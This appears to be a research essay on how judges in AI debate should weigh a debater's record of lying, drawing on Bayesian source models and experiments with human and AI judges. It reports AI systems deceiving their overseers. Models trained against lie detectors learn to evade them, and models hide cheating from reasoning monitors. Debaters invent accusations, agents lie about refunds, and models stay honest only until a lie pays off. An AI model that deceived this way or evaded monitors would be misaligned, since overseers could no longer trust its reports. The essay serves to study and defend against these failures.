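Demski observed that when both sides are playing badly, catching one side in a lie is only weak evidence about which answer is right. The judge still needs evidence that the other side's answer is correct. As debaters improve, a lie becomes stronger evidence, because a debater that knows the right figures has no reason to give false ones. Even then, it may not be decisive. For example, a judge might believe that first speakers are right 95% of the time, and that they tell a provable lie in 2% of the debates where they are right and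 20% of the debates where they are wrong. If a first speaker is caught in a lie, the judge's confidence in its answer should fall from 95% to 66%, which still favours that answer.

A lie bears more directly on the debater's other claims that the judge has to take on trust. Suppose the judge thinks there is a 90% chance that A is honest, that a dishonest A would report 1,000 clean tests whether or not it had run them, and that without the report there would be a 50% chance that A had run them. The judge should then be 91% sure that A ran the tests. If B proves that A lied about the function's history, and the judge's confidence in A's honesty falls to 20%, the judge should be only 56% sure about the tests. B's point about the empty list is unaffected, because the judge has seen the crash.

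If B is a copy of A, the judge has also learned that B will lie when it helps its side. B's unsupported statements should therefore lose some credit too, though probably less than A's, since B may be on the side that doesn't need to lie. Whether the judge should punish the lie is a separate question, which depends on what the punishment would teach the model.

### When a claim changes the judge's view of its source

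A debater can lose a judge's trust without being caught in a lie, just by saying something the judge finds hard to believe. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann modeled this in 2003, and *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares their model with a rival. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a reliable source always reports the truth, and an unreliable one reports at random. The listener doesn't know which kind the source is, and each report changes the listener's view of both the claim and the source.

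Suppose a listener thinks a source has a 70% chance of being reliable and a claim has a 5% chance of being true. A reliable source asserts the claim only if it is true, while an unreliable one asserts it half the time whether or not it is true. In 10,000 such cases, the claim is true in 500, and reliable sources assert it in 350 of these and unreliable ones in 75. The claim is false in the other 9,500, and unreliable sources assert it in 1,425 of these. Of the 1,850 assertions, 425 are true and 350 come from reliable sources. Hearing one surprising assertion therefore raises the listener's probability for the claim from 5% to 23% and cuts trust in the source from 70% to 19%.

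In general, if *h* is the prior chance of the claim, *r* the chance that the source is reliable, and *a* the chance that an unreliable source makes the assertion, then

P(claim given assertion) = *h*(*r* + (1 − *r*)*a*) / [*h*(*r* + (1 − *r*)*a*) + (1 − *h*)(1 − *r*)*a*]

P(reliable given assertion) = *hr* / [*hr* + (1 − *r*)*a*]

Trust rises when *h* is greater than *a* and falls when it is smaller. The loss of trust carries over to later statements. If the same source next asserts something with a prior of 50%, the listener should give it 59%, down from the 85% it would have given before the surprising claim. But a debater that wants to win doesn't choose its claims by coin flip. If an unreliable debater would always assert the claim, *a* is 1, the probability of the surprising claim rises only to 15%, and trust falls to 10%.

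The rival model, by Erik Olsson, also allows for a source that consistently lies. Once a listener's average estimate of a source's accuracy falls below half, the listener treats each of the source's assertions as evidence that the assertion is false. Merdes and colleagues find it troubling that a listener's starting opinions can decide whether the same report supports a claim or undermines it. They suggest that leaving habitual liars out of the model may make beliefs more accurate if such liars are rare, because listeners would not mistake other people for liars. Piovarchy's argument that anti-reliable sources are rare supports this suggestion.

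People's behaviour seems closer to Olsson's model. Collins and colleagues asked 99 people to rate, from 0 to 10, how convincing they found claims such as "One of the best remedies against a severe cough is valium". They then attributed each claim to a source, such as a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict, and asked for a new rating. Reliable sources raised the ratings by about 1.8 points. Unreliable sources lowered them by about 0.7, and by about 1.7 in a repeat with 79 other people. So people treated a distrusted speaker's support for a claim as a reason to disbelieve it, which is rarely justified.

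A speaker's claims also affected how reliable people judged the speaker to be. Among 131 people who rated the source, an expected claim raised its rated reliability by about half a point and an unexpected one lowered it by about 1.1, although the repeat of this experiment left the second effect uncertain. A last experiment, with 416 people, did not mention reliability. Participants rated a neutral claim about 0.6 points higher when the speaker had previously said something expected rather than surprising. These were bare assertions with nothing to check, so *c* was zero and the source had its maximum influence. The effects should be smaller in a debate that includes evidence.

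An honest debater is at a disadvantage here, because its useful points are often the ones the judge doesn't expect. A judge who starts with a false belief and hears the truth may trust the honest debater less for saying it, and then give less weight to its next point.

The judge can avoid this problem by checking claims. If the judge in the worked example checks the surprising claim and finds it true, trust in the source should rise from 70% to 82%. If the claim is false, trust should fall to zero, because reliable sources in this model never err (a real judge would allow for honest mistakes). Without a check, the claim left trust at 19%, so a single successful check greatly helps an honest debater who makes an unlikely claim.

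Agreement between sources can also make an unlikely claim credible. *Testimony* (2003), a chapter of Bovens and Hartmann's book *Bayesian Epistemology*, deals with the puzzle that a less plausible report from several independent witnesses can earn more confidence than a more plausible one. Suppose two witnesses, each with a 50% chance of being reliable, name the same culprit, and unreliable witnesses pick a name at random. With two equally likely suspects, the listener should be 90% sure that the named person is guilty. With 100 suspects, that person was initially much less likely to be guilty, but the listener should be 99% sure, because two witnesses picking at random would rarely pick the same name.

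The two debaters in AI debate are usually copies of one model, so their guesses aren't independent. If the model tends to invent a particular answer, both copies may well invent the same one. When both debaters accept an odd statement that the judge can't check, the judge should give their agreement little more weight than one debater's word.

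## What a penalty for past deception teaches a debater

In the example where A gave the right total of 172 primes but false counts for the two halves of the range, catching the lie lowered the judge's confidence in A's answer only from 95% to 66%. That small drop is sensible for someone who wants to know how many primes there are, but the judge's confidence makes a poor reward. Suppose training rewards each debater with the probability that the judge gives its answer, much as in Bowman's version of debate. A then gets 0.66 for a debate in which it was caught lying, and B gets 0.34 for catching it. If B catches such lies one time in ten, getting caught lowers A's average reward by about 0.03 per debate, so A benefits from any lie that gains it more than that.

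### When the right verdict is the wrong reward

Demski argued against having the judge simply report its honest opinion, because the arguments barely change the judge's opinion early in training, when it trusts neither debater, or late in training, when it trusts the first speaker. He compared this with school debating, where judges who voted for the side they believed would usually fail to reward good arguments, partly because the topics are familiar and a speech seldom changes anyone's mind.

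Kosoy defended honest judging and suggested getting past the early stage by first training the debaters on human debates. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) describes a similar approach. The researchers trained a small Llama model on transcripts of debates about short stories, some by people and some by GPT-4, and then had it debate copies of itself. They rewarded each speech according to how confident the judge would probably be in the speaker's side at the end. The judge could read only the passages the debaters quoted, and its accuracy rose by 4 percentage points as the debaters improved. Its accuracy did not rise when the researchers trained a lone consultant to persuade it.

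So an honest opinion can work as a reward, but Arnesen and colleagues had favourable conditions. They assigned the sides and shuffled the speaking order, which removed the first speaker's advantage. A quotation from the story can also change a judge's mind at once, whereas in Demski's sum every step looks equally unsupported until the debaters reach two numbers the judge can add.

### A discount that never changes

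Source discounting adds a second problem. As a simple model, let *s* be the strength of a debater's argument and *d* the discount the judge applies because of its record, and suppose that

P(win) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s* − *d*))

This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that is steep in the middle and flat at both ends.

| Strength of argument | Chance of winning, no discount | Chance of winning, discount of 4 |
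|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.88 |

Without a discount, a debater that improves its argument from 0 to 2 raises its chance of winning by 38 percentage points. With a discount of 4, the same improvement raises it by only 10 points, and training may fail to reinforce it. In the DeepMind experiments described in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the judge voted eight times on each exchange and the reward was the average vote. Under that setup, the discounted debater's weak argument would get no votes 86% of the time, and its better argument would get none 36% of the time. In nearly a third of comparisons, both would score zero and the reward would not favor the better one.

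The lower rows of the table show the opposite. A debater that improves from 4 to 6 gains less than 2 points if the judge trusts it and 38 if the judge doesn't. A discount can therefore act like a handicap in golf, which gives a strong player something to strive for, while a weak one gives up. (All this assumes that the discount falls on one side only. Between two copies of one model it largely cancels.)

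The more serious problem is that the discount applies equally to honest and dishonest arguments. Suppose an honest argument has a strength of 2 and adding a lie raises it to 3. Without a discount, the lie raises the chance of winning from 0.88 to 0.95. With a discount of 4, the same lie raises it from 0.12 to 0.27, so the discount roughly doubles the reward for lying. Buhl and colleagues require that when both debaters play their best, no dishonest answer earns more than the honest one. A discount on everything a debater says can't ensure this, because it never changes which of two arguments does better.

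In a side experiment, the DeepMind researchers used an answer key to reward a critic for convincing the judge of the truth. The critic improved slowly, although the same model learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when they trained it only for that. They suspected that the judge's verdicts were too hard to change or too noisy. A judge that distrusts a debater from the start would presumably slow the debater's learning in much the same way.

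### Penalties for what the debater does

Now suppose the judge applies the discount of 4, which rewarded lying when it was permanent, only after catching the debater in a lie during this debate. An honest argument wins 88% of the time. A lie wins 95% of the time if the judge misses it and 27% if the judge catches it, so the discount now discourages lying unless the judge catches fewer than about one lie in ten.

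More generally, if a lie gains *g* and the judge catches it with probability *q*, the penalty must be larger than *g* / *q* to deter it. Here *g* is about 0.07, so if the judge catches only one lie in a hundred, the penalty must be larger than about seven wins. No penalty deters a lie that the judge never catches.

The simplest rule of this kind is that the first debater caught in a falsehood loses. Demski liked this rule at first because it seemed to train debaters to stay honest for longer and longer, but rejected it because it favours a debater that says almost nothing. Honest mistakes make this problem worse. If an honest debater gets 5% of its claims wrong and supports its answer with ten claims, there is a 40% chance that at least one is false, so it would do better to explain less.

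Christiano's rules are meant to punish a false supporting claim without counting it against the answer. Under the rules OpenAI was using at the end of 2019, a disagreement over a smaller claim decided the whole debate. A would then lose over its false count of primes even though its total was right, which is a reasonable reward for A but a bad verdict on the question. In 2020 he sketched a revision in which the debaters settle the smaller claim, then return to the original question, where they may argue afresh or concede. The debater that made the untenable claim is eventually penalized for it, in addition to whatever it won or lost in the smaller dispute. A could therefore be penalized for its false counts of the two halves while the judge went on believing the total of 172. His preference for answers that come with support keeps a debater from winning by staying silent.

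A penalty also has to come in time. Demski pointed out that if debaters know when a debate will end, they can make an indefensible claim in the last turn, when nobody can answer it. In the turn before, they can make a claim that would take two turns to refute, and so on back to the start. He suggested ending debates at a random point, so that every statement gets the same expected scrutiny. Christiano's rule for unchallenged claims already gives little credit to claims made at the last minute.

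When debaters are penalized for falsehood, they can also gain by accusing their opponents of it, even falsely. When the DeepMind researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to short replies, critics made up quotations from the solution or said that the solver had misread the question, and the judge was easily swayed. Critics prompted to mislead the judge invented arithmetic errors, and still did so after training. Telling critics to be honest helped little. Those instructed to confirm correct solutions often did so early in training but rarely by the end, since they received more reward when the judge rejected the solution. Letting the solver reply made the weak judge's verdicts more reliable, though the solver also began using capital letters and making accusations of its own.

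The rules can help reward honesty even before the opponent has learned to play well. Under the protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning that an honest debater on the right side wins whatever its opponent does. The older prover-estimator protocol guaranteed only that B has some strategy to beat each dishonest strategy A might try, and B might need a different one each time. Making honesty dominant answers part of Demski's worry about early training, when opponents still play badly.

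Holland and colleagues propose discounting a debater's arguments according to its conduct. The cross-examining debater assigns weights to the debaters' contributions, and a debater that keeps departing from what human judges would say gets less weight and so less influence over the final argument. A single slip has little effect. The scheme targets the small, consistent biases that Holland and colleagues describe, which no rule about individual falsehoods would catch.

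### Whether punishment removes deception or hides it

The calculation with *q* treats being caught as a matter of luck. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) explains that if an evaluator's mistakes are random, a model that wants to be rated truthful still does best by saying what it believes. If the mistakes follow a pattern and the model learns it, the model may do better by lying wherever the evaluator goes wrong. Suppose a judge catches 80% of lies about code. If the 20% it misses are random, a debater should expect to lose by lying. If the judge misses exactly the lies about databases, a debater can always lie about databases without being caught.

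Cundy and Gleave, of the research organisation FAR.AI, tested this on language models in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025). They created about 65,000 scenarios in which a model could either tell the truth or lie. In one, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. A lie detector read the model's internal activity. The reward was 1 for telling the truth, 2 for a lie that the detector missed and −1 for a lie that it caught, so the simulated raters preferred an undetected lie to the truth.

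If the detector catches a share *q* of lies, a lie earns 2 − 3*q* on average, so lying should stop being worthwhile once the detector catches a third of lies. But when the models learned from their own attempts, most of their answers were lies whenever the detector caught fewer than about 70% of the lies in the original data. The models had learned which lies the detector missed, so it caught a smaller share of their new lies. With a detector that caught 57% of the original lies, 93% of one model's answers were lies. With a detector that caught 95%, only 8% of a model's answers were lies.

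Two other training choices made a large difference. Models that learned from a fixed set of paired answers, instead of trying out their own, lied less than 25% of the time with any realistic detector. Strongly constraining the model to stay close to an honest starting model also reduced lying, and nearly eliminated it at a detection rate of about 70%. When Cundy and Gleave loosened that constraint, around 90% of answers became lies that the detector missed. They recommend keeping a second monitor out of training to catch models that learn to evade the first. Debaters that learn by playing against each other, as in the DeepMind experiments, try out their own arguments, so their training is closer to the riskier kind.

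Those raters preferred lies by design, which may exaggerate the danger. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) instead used coding tasks in which models cheat without encouragement, by writing the expected test answers into the program. Training against a deception detector still taught some models to hide their cheating, although others stayed honest. The cheating models hid it in two ways, one of which was to disguise the internal activity that the detector reads.

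Penalising a model's written reasoning can have the same effect. *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that another model can catch cheating by reading the first model's reasoning, but that punishing "bad thoughts" left most of the misbehaviour in place and taught the model to hide its intent. OpenAI recommended against strong pressure of this kind. If debaters reason in private before they speak, it may be better for developers to check that reasoning for deception without penalising what they find there.

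The results suggest that punishment works when the detector catches nearly all deception and the model has little room to experiment, but that otherwise it can produce a debater that still deceives and is caught less often. A judge who then discounted that debater's arguments less would be rewarding it for hiding its deception.

One alternative is to reward admissions. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early version, in which a model answers and then reports whether it broke any instructions or took shortcuts. OpenAI rewarded the report separately, so an admission didn't lower the answer's score. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, a quarter of the time GPT-5 did the task but was rewarded only for its report. A debate could copy this by asking each debater afterwards which of its own statements were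 misleading, though nobody knows how a debater with a strong reason to win would answer.

### Honest until it pays to lie

A penalty that depends on a debater's record gives the debater a reputation to protect. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modelled someone deciding whether to trust an adviser whose motives are unknown. An adviser earns credibility by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information, and can sometimes gain by exploiting that credibility. Even a hostile adviser therefore has a reason to behave like a friend for a while.

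Suppose a judge thinks there is a 50% chance that a debater is honest, and the debater then tells the truth in nine debates in a row. If a dishonest debater would have had a 40% chance of lying in each debate, it had only a 1% chance of producing this record, and the judge should be 99% sure the debater is honest. But if a dishonest debater would have waited for a more important debate before lying, it would have produced the same record, and the judge should still be at 50%.

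When a debater chooses to lie depends on what trust is worth to it. Suppose a dishonest debater gains 1 from each debate in which it tells the truth and the judge trusts it, and 3 from a successful lie, which ends the trust. With ten debates left, lying at once earns 3, while telling the truth in nine and lying in the last earns 12, so the debater waits. If a lie would earn 100 in an earlier debate, it will lie then. The threat of losing trust therefore delays small lies but doesn't prevent the one that matters most. The AI safety writer who applied Davies's rule to models warned of this "treacherous turn" in 2026.

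In Bils, Judd and Smith's (2024) model, everyone knows that a spy is hostile, but not whether it has a secret source of information. The spy waits before using what it learns so that its target grows careless. Even a debater that the judge knows is hostile could likewise keep quiet about flaws it sees, so that people underestimate what it knows.

Bergemann and colleagues point out that if developers retrain or remove the models they catch and keep the rest, repeated selection favours models that misbehave only when oversight is weak, even if no model plans to. They treat a track record from a trial period as a kind of report, which a misaligned model can falsify by behaving well until the trial ends. A bad record is therefore better evidence of dishonesty than a good record is of honesty, since a hostile model has reason to imitate an honest one, while an honest model has little reason to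 imitate a liar.

That would justify a quick loss of trust and a slow recovery, but recovery has to be possible. A debater whose reputation can't fall any further loses nothing by lying again, and it is back in the right-hand column of the table, where a lie had double the payoff. A judge can make forgiveness less risky by counting only false statements, since an honest debater may lose a debate for other reasons. *A reputation for honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2022) similarly separates a reputation for keeping one's word from a reputation for acting in a particular way. In its model, before each encounter, a patient player announces what it intends to do.

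### Paying for honesty without knowing the debater's aims

Bergemann and colleagues have a result on rewarding honesty when nobody knows what the agents want. The designer scores each agent's report by how well it predicts the other agent's report. We can adapt their example to a code review in which two agents each inspect half of a program. Half of all programs are sound, and the rest have one fault, equally likely to be in either half. An agent that finds a fault knows that the other found nothing. An agent that finds nothing thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the other found nothing too.

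The designer pays as follows:

- An agent that reports a fault gets 1 if the other reports none, and −1 if the other reports one as well.
- An agent that reports no fault gets 7/9 if the other reports none, and 1/9 if the other reports one.

If the other agent is truthful, an agent that found nothing expects a score of 5/9 for saying so and 1/3 for inventing a fault. An agent that found a fault expects 1 for reporting it and 7/9 for hiding it. Honesty earns 2/9 more in both cases. An agent that stood to gain 1 by lying for its own reasons would stop if the designer multiplied the scores by more than 4.5. Larger rewards in training take no extra resources, so the designer can raise them until they outweigh any private aim of limited size. Bergemann and colleagues mention related experiments by Qiu and colleagues (2026), in which scoring language models' answers against one another recovered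 most of the accuracy lost to deceptive fine-tuning.

Debate meets few of the conditions. The designer has to know what each kind of agent believes about the others, and those beliefs have to differ from kind to kind. But two copies of a model reading the same code may have no private findings to compare. The rewards also have to be unlimited, and a debater whose reward is the judge's confidence can never get more than 1.

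Honesty is also only one of the stable outcomes. Suppose one agent always reports a fault and the other never does, whatever they find. The first gets 1 every time and would get 7/9 if it switched, while the second gets 1/9 and would get −1 if it switched. Neither has a reason to change, and the judge learns nothing about the code. Honest reporting gives the pair a slightly higher average reward, but two copies that shared a hidden aim might still settle on the other arrangement.

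## What judges do when told who is speaking

The calculations so far show how much a judge should discount a source, but a real judge may discount it more or less. Experimenters can measure the actual discount by keeping a message the same and changing only what they tell the judge about its source.

Whether the judge then shifts by the right amount depends on what the label reveals. Suppose a judge gives even odds that the averaging function passed a set of tests, and debater A reports that it did. If A always reports a real pass but also reports a pass 40% of the time when the function failed, the report should raise the judge's estimate to 71%. If A does so for only 1% of failures, the estimate should rise to 99%. This difference in A's record changes the estimate by 28 percentage points. Once the judge has rerun the tests, A's record adds no information, and letting it affect the verdict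 is a mistake.

### Human judges

People seem to take an argument's source into account fairly well in simple cases. In the first of their two experiments, Hahn and colleagues gave 97 sixth-form students short dialogues to read. In one, Dave tells Jimmy that a drug is safe because one experiment, or fifty in another version, found no side effects. Dave read this either in the journal Science or in a junk email. The students rated how convinced Jimmy should be, from 0 to 10. A better source and more evidence each raised the rating, and together they raised it by more than the sum of their separate effects.

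In the second experiment, 120 undergraduates rated how strongly they believed that an energy drink would give them energy, before and after reading a message from either a consumer watchdog or a junk email. The source made a clear difference only for the middling message, which relied on praise from athletes. It made no significant difference to a message full of laboratory figures, or to a silly one about how the bubbles tingle. Hahn and colleagues consider this compatible with the Bayesian account. But readers had only the sender's word for the laboratory figures, so the result could also mean that they discounted the junk email too little. The rating scale was too coarse to show whether each person discounted by the right amount.

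A later study, *Because Hitler did it!* (Harris, Hsu and Madsen, 2012), did test the amount, using the argument that something must be bad because Hitler favoured it. If Hitler favoured 60% of bad policies and 20% of good ones (invented figures), his support would have a likelihood ratio of 3 and should move someone from 50% to 75% confidence that a policy is bad. In three experiments, the study compared predictions like this with how convincing people found the argument. The two matched well, without any adjustment to make them fit.

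These people discounted by about the amount Bayes' rule predicts. But in two of the experiments, the predictions were calculated from probabilities the participants had stated themselves, so someone with a mistaken view of the source could still match them. The other experiment gave participants the frequencies, which is closer to giving a judge a debater's test results.

People may find it hard to ignore information about a speaker when a rule tells them to. Bhatia and Oaksford (2015), in *Discounting testimony with the argument ad hominem*, tested a theory that an attack on someone's character should leave beliefs unchanged if it breaks the rules of the discussion. They found instead that participants were extremely sensitive to whether the attack was relevant. The researchers thought it highly unlikely that jurors could switch off this sensitivity when a court tells them to ignore a witness's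 bad character. The participants did nothing wrong by the Bayesian standard, but they discounted too much by the court's standard. An organiser who wants human judges to ignore a debater's record should probably not show it to them.

People also seem to discount too much in some cases and too little in others. Collins and colleagues' participants discounted too much when they treated a distrusted speaker's support for a claim as a reason to disbelieve it. *Under the Influence* (2026) describes research in which people's reactions to biased advisers fit an ideal Bayesian model that accounts for the adviser's motives. But it also cites evidence that listeners are not on guard against speakers who anticipate this reasoning and exploit it. For example, Debater A might volunteer one harmless failed test to look candid. Training a debater on judges' verdicts would give it an incentive to learn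 such tricks.

Telling readers that an AI wrote a message seems to have little effect on how much it persuades them. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing. The messages moved readers' views by 9.74 percentage points on average. More than 90% of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how far their views moved.

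This would be too little discounting only if the AI's message deserved less trust than the human expert's, and nothing in the labels suggested that it did. Other studies disagree about the effect of labels. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, includes an experiment in which people found arguments significantly less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from an AI than when the same arguments were labeled as coming from a human, especially a human expert. In another experiment, people who learned that advice came from an AI rated the source as less competent but were just as willing to use the advice.

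One recent experiment comes closer to the case of a deceptive debater, who is more like a speaker with a hidden instruction. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) used two warnings. The general one said that language models may present information selectively and that someone can prompt them to manipulate people. The specific one added that this AI had instructions to make the reader agree, or disagree, on the question. The intervention helped, but protection here means only that people were persuaded less, which would also happen if they ignored sound arguments along with bad ones. Without knowing how good the AI's arguments were, we can't tell whether the warned readers discounted them by the right amount.

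### AI judges

AI judges react to labels in stranger ways. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025), four models wrote 4,800 short statements on 24 contested topics. Each model then rated how much it agreed with every statement under ten conditions, for 192,000 ratings in total. One condition had no label, and the others labeled the statement as coming from a person, a person of a given nationality, or a language model.

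Without source labels, the models gave nearly every statement a high agreement score, usually 90% or more. All four gave lower scores when the author was described as "a person from China". On international politics, the drop was 24 points for Deepseek Reasoner, a Chinese model, 14 for Grok 2 and about 3 for OpenAI's o3-mini. Deepseek Reasoner's score for a statement supporting Taiwan's independence was 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China", because it expected a Chinese person to support the One-China principle. Grok 2's score for a statement in favour of universal public healthcare fell from 95% to 0% when the author was described as American.

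Germani and Spitale think the models infer what view the author would be expected to hold and judge the statement by how well it fits. This is the wrong way to discount, because someone who speaks against their own government's position is, if anything, more likely to be sincere. A judge that treated the label "deceptive" in the same way might reject a debater's honest admission because a deceptive debater wouldn't be expected to make it.

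Labels can also change scores when they carry no information. In Chae, Kim and colleagues' (2026) *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, ten models repeatedly chose 20 story elements from a list of 200, then scored one another's selections from 1 to 7. The models wrote no prose, so writing style couldn't affect the scores. The researchers paired selections that a judge had scored almost equally without labels, then labeled each one "your own selection" or "another language model", sometimes falsely. Selections labeled as the judge's own averaged 4.9 and those labeled as another model's averaged 4.5, regardless of which model had made them, and the difference was in the same direction for all ten judges.

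Reading a judge's explanations may not reveal its bias towards certain sources. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that AI judges most favoured responses labelled as an expert's, followed by a human's, a language model's and an unknown source's, but hardly ever mentioned the label in their reasons. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) tested 90 texts under different filenames and found a small, lasting preference for human authors over AI ones. A label's effect on a particular text was often larger than this general preference, so subtracting a fixed amount from every score wouldn't correct the bias. Texts without an informative label often did worse than texts labelled as human or AI. An organiser who hides only one debater's record may therefore be penalising that debater.

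The bias can also run towards trusting others too much. In multi-agent debate, which differs from AI debate in having no separate judge, several models answer a question, read one another's answers, revise their own and then vote. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, looked at what happened when an agent disagreed with a peer. They called the rate at which it switched to the peer's answer its conformity, and the rate at which it kept its own answer its obstinacy. In their model,

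conformity − obstinacy = [(*b*₂ − *b*₁) + (*w*₂ − *w*₁)] / *T*

Here *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the agent's existing beliefs in its own answer and the peer's, *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the extra weights it gives each answer because of who gave it, and *T* is the total weight of its beliefs after the update. If the agents are copies of one model, the difference between *b*₁ and *b*₂ should average to zero over many disagreements. Any gap that remains comes from the labels "self" and "peer".

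Choi and colleagues tested five models on four sets of questions, and in 18 of the 20 combinations, labels identifying the speakers made agents defer more to their peers. The effect was largest on medical questions, where copies of Qwen-32B switched to the peer's answer 80% of the time and kept their own 19% of the time. Without the labels, the figures were 51% and 49%. Copies of the same model deserve equal weight, so the agents that saw labels discounted their peers' answers too little.

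With the labels removed, agents that had been right abandoned their answer for a peer's wrong one 64% less often on the same questions, but agents that had been wrong also adopted a peer's right answer 15% less often. That is a good tradeoff when the agents are equal copies, but it would be a worse one if some agents knew more than others, because the labels would then carry information.

Chae and colleagues' judges marked down work attributed to "another language model", while Choi and colleagues' agents deferred to a "peer". Chae's task was a matter of taste and Choi's had right answers, but the two labels meant much the same thing and had opposite effects. It would be hard to predict from either result how a debate judge would use a debater's record.

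Two further experiments suggest that AI judges often fail to use relevant information about sources. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) gave models false claims about invented people, backed by one or more news reports. Two smaller judges believed far more of the claims when there were three reports instead of one, even with a note explaining that all the reports were reprints of a single story. Reprints add no evidence, so these judges discounted too little. A judge in an AI debate would make the same mistake by counting agreement between two copies of one model as independent confirmation. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the note and, when allowed to, answered "unsure" every time, but this doesn't show that it could have spotted the common source without the note.

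*Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested judges that could check the facts. In one case, two judges checked a database transfer and confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. One of them had also seen a false note from an "expert" who had screened the work beforehand. That judge deferred to the expert and gave the transfer a failing score of 0.70, while the other gave it 0.99. This is the clearest mistake by the standard of the rerun tests, because the judge had already seen evidence that should have made the expert's opinion irrelevant.

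### How distrust affects checking

Distrust can also change how closely a judge examines an argument. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) had 18 models act as customer-service agents. In a typical case, a shop owes a customer a refund to their card but would prefer not to pay it. Each model first had to answer a neutral question to show that it knew what the customer was owed, so a later denial couldn't be an honest mistake. Some agents had only a business reason to deny the refund, and others had instructions to lie.

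The customer was a model too, and it began with low, medium or high trust in the agent. It could always look up the shop's policy, and did so more readily when it trusted the agent less. The table covers the 11 models that lied often enough for a useful comparison.

| | Low trust | High trust |
|---|---|---|
| Business incentive only: lies that succeeded | 18% | 58% |
| Business incentive only: lies that the customer detected | 72% | 32% |
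| Instructed to lie: lies that succeeded | 5% | 43% |
| Instructed to lie: lies that the customer detected | 95% | 57% |

The agents lied about equally often regardless of the customer's level of trust, in about 38% of cases when given an incentive to lie and 91% when instructed to. With an incentive alone, about 7% of customers at low trust and 22% at high trust lost out to a successful lie.

Suppose a coin toss assigns debater A's side, A lies whenever it is on the wrong side, and the judge detects lies at the rates in the table's second row. Misplaced trust then makes the judge overconfident and makes the claims that pass its scrutiny less likely to be true. A trusting judge who starts 90% sure that A is right and finds nothing wrong will end up 93% sure, but A's claims that pass this judge's scrutiny will be true only 60% of the time. A suspicious judge who starts at 50% and finds nothing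 wrong will end up 78% sure and will be right 78% of the time.

The designers made the customer respond to distrust by checking, so the experiment shows what happens when distrust leads to checking, not that it does so in people. The figures also cover only lies. They don't show how often a distrustful customer wrongly rejected an honest refusal, so a customer with low trust may still have been too distrustful overall.

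*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested how well AI judges could spot out-of-date documents with the help of an incomplete record. The judges relied on the record and missed faults that fell in its gaps. When the experimenters warned them that the record was incomplete or gave it a lower standing, Gemini and GPT-5.5 again caught most or all of those faults, and Claude caught seven of the eight it had stopped catching. Gemma, the only open-weight judge, hardly responded and never caught more than 5 of 24. But the other three judges' false alarms rose to about the level they had reached with no record at all.

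The warning seems to have made these judges stop using the record instead of weighing each item in it. They went from discounting too little to discounting too much. A judge that treated a debater this way after a warning would be following Davies's rule for liars.

### Whether a transcript can be anonymous

If labels mislead judges this much, organisers could remove them, as several of the proposals for hiding speaking order would. This works only if the judge can't recognise a debater from its writing. In October 2025 such recognition seemed unlikely. *Know Thyself?* (2025) asked ten models which of the ten had written a text, and they did little better than the 10% expected from guessing. Earlier studies of whether models recognise their own writing had conflicted, according to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). Some found a modest ability, while another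 found that models picked the answer they thought best.

It no longer looks safe to assume that a judge can't identify an unnamed speaker, at least when the judge is one of the strongest models. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single story, news article or opinion piece and asked which AI had written it, with no web access or list of candidates. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right developer for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Models can also recognise human writers. Claude Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 55% of 15,000 anonymous reviews for a 2020 machine-learning conference, none of which had ever been public.

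Judges were much worse at recognizing models from eight other developers, with rates of 35% or less, and they usually mistook Moonshot's Kimi K3 for Claude. A judge that discounts arguments by their style could therefore apply one model's bad record to another. Even identifying the right developer may not be enough, since one version's record can be a poor guide to the next.

Having another model reword the debaters' speeches would disguise their style, but a debater's choice of objections might still identify it. In Chae and colleagues' experiment, ten models made selections without writing anything, and a simple classifier could still tell which model had made a selection 51% of the time.

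The problem is smaller in AI debate, partly because two copies of one model write alike, so the judge can't tell them apart by style. Debate judges are also deliberately weaker than the debaters, and Desai and colleagues found that a model's skill at telling human from AI writing closely followed its general ability. Identifying the developer is presumably harder still. Speeches can also be very short, which gives the judge less evidence.

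Judges that can recognise a source also don't necessarily act on it. When Chae and colleagues' judges scored unlabelled selections, they seemed to prefer their own work, but this preference vanished once the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same score. So removing labels may remove most of the bias even where a judge could work out who was speaking if it tried. Removing labels is least likely to work in consultancy, or when two different models debate before a strong judge.

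### The experiment nobody has run

No experiment appears to have told debate judges that a particular debater tends to deceive and then measured how their verdicts changed. Barnes and colleagues' judges knew that one debater was not being truthful, but had to work out which. The studies of source labels used essays, statements, summaries or single answers, with no opponent to reply.

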